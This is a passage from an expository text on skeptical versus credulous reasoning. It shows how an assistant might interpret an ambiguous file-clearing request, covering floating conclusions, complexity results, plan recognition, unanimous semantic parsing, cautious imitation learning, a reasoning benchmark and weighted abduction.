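3. If the program will not clear the folder, the user will ask the assistant to do it.
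4. The program is due to run.

The observation is that the user asked the assistant. Rule 3 provides an argument for this, called Asked. Two arguments, Due (from rule 1) and By-hand (from rule 2), attack Asked because both conclude that the program will clear the folder. Asked attacks By-hand in return, since a colleague steps in only if the user doesn't ask. Nothing attacks Due, so given the current facts, the user would not be expected to ask. The assistant can consider two changes, adding the fact that the program is broken and withdrawing the fact that it is due to run.

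| Change | Effect on Asked | Support for the observation |
|---|---|---|
| none | Due attacks it, and nothing attacks Due | none |
| the program is broken | the new fact attacks Due and By-hand | skeptical |
| the program is not due to run | Due disappears, and Asked and By-hand attack each other | credulous only |
| both | Due disappears, and the new fact attacks By-hand | skeptical |

In the third row, one extension contains the request and in another a colleague starts the program, so the change makes the request possible but not certain.

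Booth and colleagues find these explanations through a dialogue between two imaginary players. The opponent attacks the observation, and the proponent answers each attack with a hypothesis, which rules out every framework where the answer would fail. The proponent may answer By-hand by saying that the program is broken, which leaves the second and fourth rows. The proponent may then answer Due in the same way, which leaves the second row, or by denying that the program was due to run, which leaves the fourth. To prove credulous support, but not skeptical support, the proponent may also use an argument in its own defense. The proponent can then use Asked to attack By-hand in return, which adds the third row.

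The answers to the two questions interact. A stricter requirement on explanations leaves fewer of them, so the skeptical rule, which accepts only hypotheses found in all of them, can permit more. If an explanation must make the request follow in every extension, only the second and fourth rows qualify. Both contain "the program is broken", so that hypothesis is necessary, and a skeptical assistant might start repairing the program. If one extension is enough, the third row also qualifies. The fault is then merely relevant, and a skeptical assistant would check the schedule first.

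### Conclusions that float

The drafts leave the folder in all three extensions of the default theory, but they are deleted in E_A and E_B and archived in E_C. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta coined the term "floating conclusion" for a result like this, which every extension supports but through conflicting arguments. The recent finals stay in the folder in every extension, but this is not a floating conclusion because the same default supports it each time.

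Whether a skeptical reasoner accepts floating conclusions depends on the order of two steps, and Horty describes both orders. The reasoner can first find the arguments that all the extensions share and then see what those arguments support, or first see what each extension supports and then find the conclusions they share. In the folder example, the first order leads the reasoner to conclude only that the recent finals stay, while the second also leads to the conclusion that the drafts leave.

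Horty argues that a skeptic may reasonably refuse the extra conclusion. He imagines that his parents are dying, that each has half a million dollars, and that he wants to put a large deposit on a yacht. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits from at least one of them. His extremely reliable brother writes that their father is leaving everything to the brother and their mother everything to Horty. His equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving everything to the sister and their father everything to Horty. Both letters imply that Horty will get half a million dollars, but they can't both be right. Once he knows that one of his siblings is wrong, he can easily imagine that both are, and that he will inherit nothing.

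Most of the people Horty asked were also suspicious of the conclusion. He invites anyone who isn't to imagine that only the brother's letter had arrived, and then to consider whether also receiving the sister's letter should make them less confident in the inheritance. If it should, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a single unopposed argument.

Horty finds that the usual acceptance of floating conclusions rests on an unstated assumption that one of the extensions must be correct. Each extension is what some credulous reasoner would believe, and he sees no reason why a skeptic should assume that one of these reasoners is right. In the folder example, the assumption is that the user means A, B or C.

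Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replied that such examples contain information that the formal version leaves out. A contradiction between two witnesses is a reason to distrust both. If the designer writes this principle down as a rule, it blocks both testimonies, and the doubtful conclusion no longer appears in every extension. The logic can still accept floating conclusions where no such principle applies. In one of his cases, a man was born in the Netherlands but has a Norwegian name. He is presumably either Dutch or Norwegian, and people of both nationalities tend to like ice skating. The two clues conflict, but neither makes the other less trustworthy, so it is reasonable to conclude that he likes skating. Another case involves two interpretations of a legal rule. If the defendant is liable under both, the judge does not need to choose between them.

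Prakken also warns that skeptics can discard too much. In an approach that Horty favored, two equally strong arguments that conflict both drop out immediately and have no further effect. Suppose a storage policy says to purge files more than a year old unless somebody wants them, and the only sign that anybody wants the old finals is reading A. Reading B contradicts A, so both drop out. Nothing then opposes the policy, so the assistant purges 50 final reports that somebody may want. Makinson and Schlechta called contested arguments like A and B zombies, because they are not alive but can still affect other arguments. Grounded semantics handles them properly, because it doesn't accept reading A but still lets A's attack keep the purge policy out of the grounded extension.

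The disagreement has since narrowed. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, compared ten examples and judged that people would accept the floating conclusion in four and reject it in six. They had asked people informally, mostly academics, so the tally is only a rough guide. They propose accepting floating conclusions by default and name two reasons for an exception: a conflict that discredits the sources, as with the siblings, and a plausible compromise from which the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, if Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, it may well be orange, so it is wrong to conclude that the cup is a primary color but safe to conclude that its color has a longer wavelength than blue.

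Neither exception applies to the drafts. The three readings all interpret one message, just as the two legal interpretations both interpret one rule, and the plausibility of A is no reason to distrust what the user wrote. If instead one colleague reported that the user wanted only the drafts deleted and another reported that the user wanted everything archived, the case would resemble the siblings' letters, and the assistant should wonder whether either colleague had talked to the user. The user might want a compromise, with some drafts deleted and others archived, but all the drafts would still leave the folder.

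The conclusion about the drafts also holds when the defaults are split more finely, but the conclusion about the yacht does not. If each sibling's letter counts as two statements, one about the father's money and one about the mother's, the default theory has four extensions, and in one of them Horty inherits nothing. He mentions this as a possible objection to his example, but thinks it wrong to tailor the inputs to get the desired answer. Splitting the folder readings into separate defaults for "old" and "clear out" also gives four extensions. The new one archives the drafts and leaves the old finals, so the drafts are cleared out in all four.

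What remains is the chance that the list of readings leaves out what the user meant, which no logic can rule out.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant is about to do. Horty considers the objection that a floating conclusion would be good enough if the deposit on the yacht were one dollar. He replies that logics of this kind would then have to grade conclusions by how firmly the premises support them, instead of sorting them into those that follow and those that don't. An assistant needs such grading, because a floating conclusion can justify moving 40 drafts to a holding area but not destroying them.

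Courts face the same choice. In an example from Schuster and colleagues, police stop a man with stolen jewelry in his car. He either stole it or bought it from the thief, and both are crimes. They say a German court may convict him of whichever crime carries the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court cannot convict him without evidence of which one he committed. The German court acts much as a skeptical assistant does with the drafts, relying on what the explanations share and choosing the milder action.

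### What the answers cost to compute

Computer scientists classify these questions by how the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the problem. A question is in the class P if an algorithm can answer it in time that grows only polynomially. For a question in NP, a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a question in coNP, a no answer has such a proof. The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are a level higher. Yes answers in Σ₂ᵖ and no answers in Π₂ᵖ also have short proofs, but checking one may require solving an NP or coNP question. A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

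| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | P |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in at least one stable extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every stable extension? | coNP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does the conclusion hold in at least one extension of a default theory? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
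| Does it hold in every extension of a default theory? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is the hypothesis relevant? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it necessary? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

The last four rows are for theories in ordinary propositional logic. If the background theory contains only simple if-then rules called Horn clauses, deciding relevance is only NP-complete and deciding necessity is only coNP-complete.

With preferred extensions, the skeptical question is harder than the credulous one. To show that an argument is in some preferred extension, it is enough to produce one admissible set that contains it. To show that it is not in all of them, one must produce a preferred extension without it and also prove that no larger admissible set contains that extension. *On Concise Encodings of Preferred Extensions* notes that checking whether a given set is a preferred extension is already coNP-complete. In *The Computational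 Complexity of Ideal Semantics I*, Dunne found that questions about the ideal extension are typically harder than credulous acceptance but, to his surprise, easier than skeptical acceptance.

The grounded extension is the strictest of these tests and also takes the least computation. But it excludes floating conclusions, so the assistant could not move the drafts under this test.

None of this matters for a request with three readings, since the assistant can check every extension almost instantly. But if a designer gave each of the 50 old finals its own pair of conflicting arguments, "delete this file" and "leave this file", there would be 2⁵⁰ preferred extensions, or about a million billion, and checking them all would take much longer. Grouping the files, as the three readings do, avoids this problem.

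Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, report that most of the central problems are hard in general but that restrictions on the pattern of attacks can make them easier. The file-by-file framework is one of the easier cases, despite its size, because every attack in it is mutual. Every argument can therefore defend itself and belongs to some preferred extension. An argument belongs to every preferred extension only if nothing attacks it, which a program can check without listing any extensions.

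For less convenient frameworks, *Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments*, by Bengel, Thimm and colleagues, presents methods for finding all the arguments a credulous or skeptical reasoner may accept. One baseline tests the arguments one at a time, and the other lists all the extensions. The paper compares the running times of both with those of several optimized versions.

An assistant that answers users in real time also needs a rule for searches it can't finish. A credulous search can stop as soon as it finds one extension that contains the conclusion. A skeptical search that has found no counterexample after two seconds hasn't proved the conclusion, because an extension it hasn't checked might omit it. The assistant should therefore not count a conclusion as skeptically accepted until the search finishes. It can still act on the grounded extension, which it can compute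 quickly and whose arguments belong to every preferred extension.

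## Acting only on what every explanation supports

The skeptical rule gives up some correct actions to avoid wrong ones. Researchers have tried it on problems as different as guessing what a cook is making and doing a travel agent's job.

### What the simplest plans have in common

Plan recognition means working out what people are trying to do from some of their actions. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, defined it skeptically. If several plans could explain the observations, the recognizer concludes whatever the simplest of them have in common.

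The designer first writes an event hierarchy, which records which events are kinds of other events and which are steps in them. Making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles, for example, and boiling is a step in making a pasta dish. Events that are not steps in anything larger are called End events. Kautz's smallest example has four:

| End event | Steps |
|---|---|
| go hiking | go to the woods |
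| hunt | get a gun, go to the woods |
| rob a bank | get a gun, go to the bank |
| cash a check | go to the bank |

Suppose the recognizer learns only that someone got a gun. According to the hierarchy, hunters and bank robbers get guns, but it doesn't follow that anyone who gets a gun is a hunter or a robber. To reason backwards from steps to plans, Kautz adds closed-world assumptions, which treat the hierarchy as complete:

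- The listed kinds of an event are the only kinds.
- Two kinds of event do not overlap unless the hierarchy lists something that belongs to both.
- Any event that is not an End event is a step in some larger event on the list.

He then adds a preference for simplicity, which is that the person is pursuing as few End events as the observations allow.

A covering model is a full description of what might be going on, in which some End event accounts for everything that happens. A minimum covering model uses the fewest End events. The gun observation has two minimum covering models, one with a hunt and one with a robbery. The recognizer accepts only what holds in both, so it concludes that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. It can't determine which, or predict whether the person will be in the woods or at the bank.

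Now suppose the recognizer also receives the observation that the person went to the bank. The person could be robbing it, or could be going hunting and cashing a check on the way. The robbery explains both observations with one End event, while the alternative needs two, so the recognizer keeps only the first explanation and infers a robbery. If its input already rules out a robbery, no single End event explains both observations, and it infers that the person is hunting and cashing a check.

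The recognizer can reach useful conclusions without identifying the plan. If a cook is making noodles and has no cream for an Alfredo sauce, the only dishes left in Kautz's small cookbook are spaghetti marinara and spaghetti pesto. The recognizer can predict that the cook will boil water and conclude that the noodles are spaghetti. The conclusion that they are spaghetti is a floating conclusion, because it follows from either of two incompatible dishes. Kautz's theory supports this conclusion, but his program did not draw it, because he had restricted its inferences to keep it fast.

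In another of his examples, a user types three commands: copy the file "foo" to "bar", copy "jack" to "sprat", and delete "foo". The hierarchy contains two End events, renaming a file and modifying one. People sometimes rename a file by copying it under a new name and deleting the original. To modify a file, they copy it as a backup, edit the original and delete the backup. The recognizer concludes that the user has renamed "foo" to "bar", and it can point out that a single move command would have done the same.

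The copy of "jack" could be the start of either plan. Both plans end with a deletion, but renaming would delete "jack" and modifying would delete "sprat". An assistant could therefore predict that the user will delete something, but it could not safely delete either one itself.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the likeliest

The conclusions in these examples depend largely on the preference for fewer plans. Without it, the gun and the trip to the bank would support only the conclusion that the person is either robbing the bank or both hunting and cashing a check. Peter van Beek, in *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition*, asked when this preference leads to the most probable plan. He used a smaller plan library with no hiking, in which hunting requires only a gun, and gave Kautz's closed-world assumptions a probabilistic form.

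Each possible observation then puts a condition on the probabilities:

- After the gun and the bank, the heuristic prefers the robbery, so P(rob) must exceed P(hunt and cash a check).
- After the gun alone, it is indifferent between hunting and robbing, so P(hunt) must equal P(rob).
- After the bank alone, P(cash a check) must equal P(rob) for the same reason.

In this library, the heuristic therefore agrees with probability only if the three basic plans are equally likely. In a larger library, any two basic plans that share a step must be equally likely, and so must any two connected by a chain of basic plans in which each shares a step with the next. For example, hunting and cashing a check have no step in common, but each shares one with robbery, so all three must have the same probability.

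Real plans are rarely so close in probability. Suppose that on a given day a person has a 0.02 probability of going hunting, 0.1 of cashing a check and 0.0001 of robbing a bank. If hunting and cashing a check are independent, the probability of both is 0.002, which is 20 times that of the robbery, yet the recognizer still infers a robbery. Van Beek makes the same point with a police officer, who has an innocent reason to carry a gun into a bank. He also doubts that plans are independent. A video store near his house shares a plaza with a pizza place, so he is more likely to buy pizza on an evening when he rents a video. When errands go together like this, explanations that combine two plans are even more likely.

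A skeptical recognizer does not need plans to be equally likely. That requirement comes from treating indifference between hunting and robbing as a claim that they are equally probable, but "hunting or robbing" is true whichever the person is planning. The recognizer does need the explanations it discards to be improbable. In the bank example, it discards the most likely explanation, so the one that remains is wrong most of the time.

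Kautz acknowledges that his theory is too weak for purposes that require the most likely plan rather than a list of possible ones.

### A parser that answers only when every mapping agrees

If a user asks "How many painkillers should I take?", a system that doesn't know should say so. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, start from this example and build a semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into formal database queries. It learns from pairs of sentences and queries, which do not show which word produced which part of the query. Suppose it has three pairs:

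| Sentence | Symbols in the query |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
| area of Iowa | area, IA |

In the simplest version of the method, a mapping assigns each word a collection of symbols, possibly none, and translates a sentence by pooling the symbols of its words. "Iowa" must produce IA and "Ohio" must produce OH. But the symbol "city" could come from the word "cities" or "in", and the symbol "area" could come from the word "area" or "of", so four mappings fit the data.

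The parser answers only if every mapping that fits the data gives the same output. For "area of Ohio", all four mappings produce "area, OH", so it answers, although that phrase is not in the data. For "area in Ohio", each mapping produces a different output, so it replies "don't know", although any English speaker would understand the phrase. All four outputs contain OH, but the parser does not report that either. An office assistant built the same way would leave the drafts in the folder because the readings differ on the old final reports.

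Khani and colleagues found that comparing two mappings is enough to tell whether all of them agree, even though there are infinitely many once fractional counts are allowed. Any blend of two mappings that fit the data also fits the data, so the mappings form a solid shape with no gaps or dents. The program picks one mapping from the interior of this shape and another at random from a small ball around it. If any mappings in the shape disagree about a sentence, the output changes as one moves through the shape, and the second mapping has zero probability of giving the same output as the first. So if the two agree, then with probability 1 they all do. Training takes one optimization, after which the parser applies only two mappings to each new sentence.

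Khani and colleagues tested the parser on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about American geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. It gave no wrong answers. It recovered the right symbols for 70 percent of the test questions, and in 84 percent of those cases there was only one known way to assemble the symbols into a query. It therefore produced complete queries for 59 percent of the test questions, answering about 165 correctly and leaving about 115 unanswered. The best conventional parser of the time had a precision and recall of 91.1 percent, or about 255 right answers and 25 wrong ones. Compared with that parser, theirs gave about 25 fewer wrong answers and about 90 fewer right ones, though they caution that the figures are not quite comparable because the other parsers relied on more hand-designed features.

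The parser is guaranteed perfect precision only if the true mapping is among those it considers. The true mapping then always fits the data, so any answer that all the fitting mappings agree on must be correct. Even an adversary who chooses the test questions can make the parser answer less often but can't make it give a wrong answer. No other method could answer more questions with the same guarantee, because for each question the parser declines, at least two mappings that fit the data give different answers.

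Real English violates the assumption. For example, "largest" means "longest" for a river but "biggest" for a city. Khani and colleagues therefore used pairs of neighboring words instead of single words, but they say their model was still wrong for GeoQuery, so the theorem does not explain the perfect score. Even with no errors in about 165 answers, the true error rate could be as high as roughly 2 percent.

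### An imitator that acts as far as its models agree

The parser can reject a mapping after one mismatch, but people are less consistent than that. A manager who usually deletes old drafts may archive some of them, and one archived draft does not rule out the theory that the manager prefers deletion. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that copies a person, whom they call the demonstrator, and allows for this kind of randomness. It keeps a collection of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability for every action, and it weights them by how well they have predicted the demonstrator's choices so far. At each step it does the following:

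1. Rank the models by weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

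Suppose the learner is standing in for the manager and has three models of what the manager does with a superseded draft:

| Model | Weight | Probability of deleting | Probability of archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

If α is 0.2, model 3 drops out because its weight is below the required 0.2. Model 2 stays because its weight is at least the 0.18 it needs. The learner then deletes the draft with probability 0.6, archives it with probability 0.1 and asks the manager with probability 0.3. If α is 0.05, model 3 stays too, so the learner never deletes a draft on its own initiative. It archives one with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.9.

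Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner started with 531,441 models of how the demonstrator chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations.

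Their first theorem limits how much the learner asks. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the true model of the demonstrator had at the start, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The left side is the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over the learner's lifetime. Because this sum is finite, the learner asks less and less often, but it may never stop asking. For example, an asking probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and produce about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

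The bound is also loose. The travel agency has 17 possible actions and α is 10⁻¹⁴, so if all the models start with equal weight, the right side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 whatever the learner does. The theorem shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but only the experiment shows that it became rare soon enough to save time.

All of this assumes that the true model of the demonstrator is in the collection. If it is, a second theorem shows that the probability that the learner never drops it is at least 1 − α/w. In the travel agency, with equal starting weights, the chance of ever dropping it is at most about five in a billion. As long as the learner keeps the true model, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that disasters the demonstrator would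 almost never cause also stay unlikely with the learner in charge, provided that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it.

Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the learner could start again after a failure. This guarantee covers a learner that cannot, which is closer to the position of an assistant working on somebody's only copy of a file. Cohen and colleagues concede that the premise is often unrealistic, since any computational model will differ from the real person. They also have no general advice on choosing α, because the right value depends on w, which the designer can only estimate.

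### Rules that must work however the gaps are filled

The parser and the imitator have the skeptical rule built in. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can satisfy it when told to. The benchmark has 600 puzzles, each with a default and several "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects that contain exceptions to it. The puzzles use abstract symbols, but one of the defaults could be read as "a document that cites a confidential document is restricted, unless it is exceptional." The model has to write a single formula that defines which documents are exceptional and makes the default hold in every world. Making every document exceptional would always work, so the benchmark also scores formulas on how few exceptions they make.

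In 195 of the puzzles, the model is given all the facts. In the other 405, some are missing, such as whether Document 7, which is unrestricted, cites a confidential document. A completion is one way of filling in all the missing facts. Under the credulous rule, used in 243 of these puzzles, a formula is valid if the default holds under at least one completion, so the formula can leave Document 7 alone on the assumption that the document cites nothing confidential. Under the skeptical rule, used in the remaining 162, the default has to hold under every completion, so the formula must also deal with the case where Document 7 does cite something confidential. A solver checks each formula exactly, first on the worlds in the puzzle and then on five new ones from the same generator.

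For each model, the table shows the percentage of puzzles where its formula was valid in all the given worlds, then the percentage where it was valid in all the new worlds.

| Model | All facts known | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 → 87 | 98 → 51 | 99 → 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 54 | 92 → 68 | 100 → 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99 → 87 | 97 → 68 | 98 → 52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96 → 88 | 95 → 85 | 96 → 69 |
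| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96 → 85 | 96 → 85 | 96 → 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 → 18 | 86 → 25 | 94 → 33 |
| Grok 4 | 87 → 61 | 92 → 72 | 89 → 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 77 → 60 | 65 → 40 | 93 → 52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60 → 58 | 73 → 66 | 83 → 71 |
| Hermes 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o | 9 → 17 | 23 → 16 | 29 → 25 |

The models handled the skeptical requirement well on the given worlds, where nine of the eleven had a higher validity rate under "every completion" than under "some completion". On the new worlds, however, validity dropped more under "every completion" for eight of the eleven. Among the formulas that stayed valid, the number of unnecessary exceptions barely rose for most models under "every completion", but typically rose by about one per world in the other two sets of puzzles.

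Long formulas were especially likely to fail in new worlds. When Batzoglou compared formulas for the same puzzles, those no longer than the one used to generate the puzzle remained valid in the new worlds 85 percent of the time, and longer ones only 28 percent. GPT-5.4 wrote by far the longest formulas. They needed the fewest exceptions on the given worlds, apparently because they listed special cases, but few of them worked in the new worlds.

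The skeptical requirement may not explain all of the larger drop. In the "every completion" puzzles, the models saw six worlds per puzzle on average, compared with eight or nine in the others, so they had less evidence from which to find a general rule. These puzzles also include two kinds of default that the others lack. All eleven models date from March 2026 or earlier, so newer models might do better.

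Still, the failures show that checking every completion covers only the ways of filling the gaps in worlds the model has seen, not new worlds. An office assistant could make the same mistake by turning a safe action into a standing rule. Moving the drafts out of the folder is right under every reading of today's request, but a rule to always move superseded drafts could be wrong next month if an auditor wants to see them.

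### Making the set larger or smaller

In each of these systems, the skeptical rule protects the user only if the truth is in the plausible set. A designer who worries that it isn't can make the set larger, but then its members agree on less.

Kautz suggests allowing for people's mistakes by adding an End event called Error that could account for any single action. The recognizer can then no longer conclude that the person with the gun is either hunting or robbing a bank, because the person might be doing something by mistake. The parser can be made to tolerate a fixed number of wrong symbols in its training data. The more it tolerates, the more mappings fit, so it keeps its perfect precision but answers fewer questions. For the imitator, halving α halves the limit on the chance of losing the true model but multiplies the limit on how much it asks by eight. In ABD, each additional missing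 fact doubles the number of completions that a formula has to satisfy.

Designers can also shrink the set of explanations, either by assumption or with evidence. Kautz's preference for fewer plans is an assumption, and it leads the recognizer to mistake a hunter with a check for a bank robber. Accurate evidence shrinks the set without that risk. Khani and colleagues found that skipping training examples whose answers already followed from earlier ones halved the number the parser needed to answer the same share of questions. The imitator gets its evidence by querying the demonstrator, most often when its models disagree most.

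A skeptical system also doesn't have to handle every question alone. Khani and colleagues suggest running a conventional parser on every question and using their own to certify the 59 percent of answers on which all the mappings agree. Where mistakes would be serious, they would pass the rest to a person.

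## Acting on a single explanation

The unanimous parser left about four questions in ten unanswered. An assistant that treated requests the same way would hand much of the work back to the user, so a designer may prefer one that picks a single reading and acts on it. That description fits three different policies:

- Act on any reading that fits. This is the credulous rule.
- Act on the best reading, meaning the one with the most support.
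- Act on the best reading only if its support reaches a commitment threshold, which the designer sets beforehand.

In the folder example, readings A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Policy | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Any reading that fits | follow A, B or C, and so delete as many as 90 files |
| Best reading | follow A and delete the 40 drafts |
| Best reading, threshold 0.5 | follow A and delete the 40 drafts |
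| Best reading, threshold 0.85 | nothing until it has more evidence |

The most likely reading of a request can still be wrong more often than right. Suppose a vague request has ten readings, each calling for a different action, and the likeliest has a probability of 0.15. An assistant that always acts on the likeliest reading will be wrong 85 percent of the time. It can decline to act only if that reading must also meet the threshold.

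### The cheapest explanation

In *Interpretation as Abduction* (1988), Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues described weighted abduction, a method for finding the best reading of a sentence. It treats understanding a sentence as explaining why it would be true, and assigns a penalty to each assumption the explanation needs. They built it into TACITUS, a system at the research institute SRI International that read short reports of machinery breakdowns. To understand the report "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm", the system had to work out which compressor the writer meant, how the oil related to the alarm, and whether "after" described the compressor or the disengaging.

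The method works like this:

1. Translate the sentence into logical statements and give each one a price, which is the cost of assuming it without proof.
2. Prove as many of the statements as possible from background knowledge.
3. For each of the others, either pay its price or assume conditions that would imply it. A rule of the form "P₁ and P₂ imply Q" has a weight for each condition. If Q costs c, then P₁ costs w₁c and P₂ costs w₂c.
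4. If two statements need the same assumption, pay for it once, at the lower of the two prices.
5. Choose the explanation with the lowest total.

The prices depend on how writers usually present information. Failing to identify a compressor costs $10 if the writer calls it "the compressor", because "the" suggests that the reader already knows which one, but only $1 if the writer calls it "a compressor".

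Suppose that in the folder request "clear out" and "old reports" each cost $10, and that a designer has written four rules, with the weights in parentheses:

- If the disk is nearly full (0.6) and the user wants files deleted (0.6), the user will write "clear out".
- If the disk is nearly full (0.6) and "old" means superseded or more than a year old (0.6), the user will write "old reports".
- If the project is finished (0.7) and the user wants files deleted (0.6), the user will write "clear out".
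- If the project is finished (0.7) and "old" means superseded (0.6), the user will write "old reports".

| What the assistant assumes | Cost if it pays for every use | Cost with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| only that the user wrote the message, with no further explanation | $20 | $20 |
| full disk, deletion, superseded or over a year old (reading B) | $24 | $18 |
| finished project, deletion, superseded (reading A) | $26 | $19 |

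The weights in each rule add up to more than 1, so assuming the conditions costs more than assuming the conclusion. Without sharing, leaving the message unexplained therefore has the lowest cost. With sharing, one assumption about the disk helps to explain both halves of the message, and its $6 cost is counted only once. Reading B then has the lowest cost, so the assistant deletes 90 files.

New facts change the totals. If the assistant checks the disk and finds it nearly full, that no longer has to be assumed, and reading B falls to $12. If the disk is half empty, reading B contradicts a known fact and is ruled out, leaving reading A with the lowest total, $19.

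These numbers favor reading B, although it had a probability of only 0.3 in the original example. The method doesn't require them to agree with probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues thought that the weights should in principle depend on probabilities, but they set them by "a rough, intuitive sense" of how much each condition contributes, then adjusted them on sample texts. The technique can explain behavior as well as sentences. In *Weighted Abduction For Plan Ascription*, Appelt and Pollack (1992) used weights to compare explanations of what people do, and argued that the approach suits reasoning about what people believe and intend.

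### When the difference is one dollar

Readings A and B differ in cost by one dollar, and that difference determines what happens to 50 final reports. Norvig and Wilensky raised this problem in 1990 in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*. They imagined a driver about to enter an intersection when a traffic officer says "don't - stop". The officer may mean "Don't stop" or "Don't. Stop." Weighted abduction picks the lower-cost interpretation, however small the difference. Norvig and Wilensky suggested that it might be more prudent to recognize the ambiguity and look for more information.

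They also objected to using one number to measure both how much an explanation assumes and how well it explains. When a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, real magic would explain it perfectly but requires a very large assumption. "Some sleight of hand" assumes little but also explains little. That may satisfy someone in the audience, but a rival who wants to steal the trick needs a fuller explanation. Likewise, "the user wants a tidier folder" assumes little but explains too little to act on.

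The method also always returns its best-scoring explanation, even if it is poor. It has no way to indicate that none of the explanations it found is good and that the search should continue. Norvig and Wilensky also understood the method to treat explanations as mutually exclusive. If John is thinking about lunch when it starts to rain, and he runs into a restaurant, hunger and rain probably both explain why. Similarly, a user may clear out a folder both because the disk is full and because the project is finished.

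One remedy is to let the user correct the ranking. *A Logical Formalisation of a Hypothesis in Weighted Abduction* (Motoura, Hoshino and colleagues, 2025) points out that weights tuned for one application will not suit every case within it, so the explanation the program ranks highest may not be the one the user finds most plausible. The researchers first had to define what a hypothesis is. In the original theory, a hypothesis is a proof, so every link in it is a logical implication. In one example, about controlling an industrial plant, opening a faucet changes "no flow" into "high flow". These states contradict each other, so one cannot imply the other. The new definition therefore allows other kinds of link, such as "action" and "cause and effect".

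The user then marks properties of the proposed hypotheses as positive, negative or neutral, and the program generates new hypotheses that fit the marks. In the folder example, the user could mark "deletes the drafts" as positive and "deletes final reports" as negative without knowing anything about prices. Motoura and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these dialogues always end. If the user has one target hypothesis in mind and judges every property by it, both of their protocols, Basic and Simple, arrive at hypotheses with the target's properties. If the user has several acceptable targets, Basic is still sure to arrive at what those targets have in common, but Simple can fail. The method assumes that the user sees the hypotheses before the assistant acts on them, and notices when a property is wrong.

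### Why speakers count on the obvious reading

Norvig and Wilensky remark that in communication "the speaker is always right". A listener who finds the best interpretation has still failed if the speaker meant something else. The best argument for committing to one reading also rests on what speakers intend, because they usually choose their words to make a particular reading stand out.

Someone who asks how late a supermarket is open might want to cash a check there, but almost anyone would assume that they want groceries. The computer scientist Sandra Carberry argued in 1990 that the speaker may be relying on this assumption. If both people know that one goal is much more likely than the others, the speaker can leave it unsaid and intend the listener to infer it. A listener who refuses to infer it misunderstands the speaker and has to ask a long series of questions. Carberry warned that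 a computer system that asked so many questions would seem "unintelligent, obtuse, and uncooperative".

She was replying to earlier systems that did not commit to a single explanation. James Allen's program divided its confidence equally among competing goals, on the grounds that a speaker would realize the listener could not tell which to choose. That reasoning fails when shared knowledge makes one goal stand out.

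The argument applies to intended recognition, in which people want others to recognize their goals. In keyhole recognition, the observer watches people who are not trying to communicate. Carberry thought default inferences were useful in both cases, but only in intended recognition can the observer assume that someone arranged the evidence to be understood. An assistant that reads "clear out the old reports" is doing intended recognition. If it notices that nobody has opened the folder for a month and infers that the project is finished, it is doing keyhole recognition, and the only support for its inference is how often such folders belong to finished projects.

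Asher and Lascarides formalize the listener's reasoning in *Intentions and Information in Discourse*. In their example, a speaker says that George Bush supports big business and then that he is sure to veto a certain bill. The listener knows that the speaker wants to convince them of the veto. People normally do what they believe will achieve their aims, so the speaker must believe that the first sentence supports the second. The first sentence would support the second if the bill were bad for big business, so the listener can conclude that it is, even without having heard of the bill.

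The user's silence about an archive can be informative in the same way. Someone who wanted the reports archived could have foreseen that "clear out" would mislead, so the wording counts against reading C. It is weaker evidence for choosing between A and B, because "old" naturally describes both superseded drafts and last year's reports.

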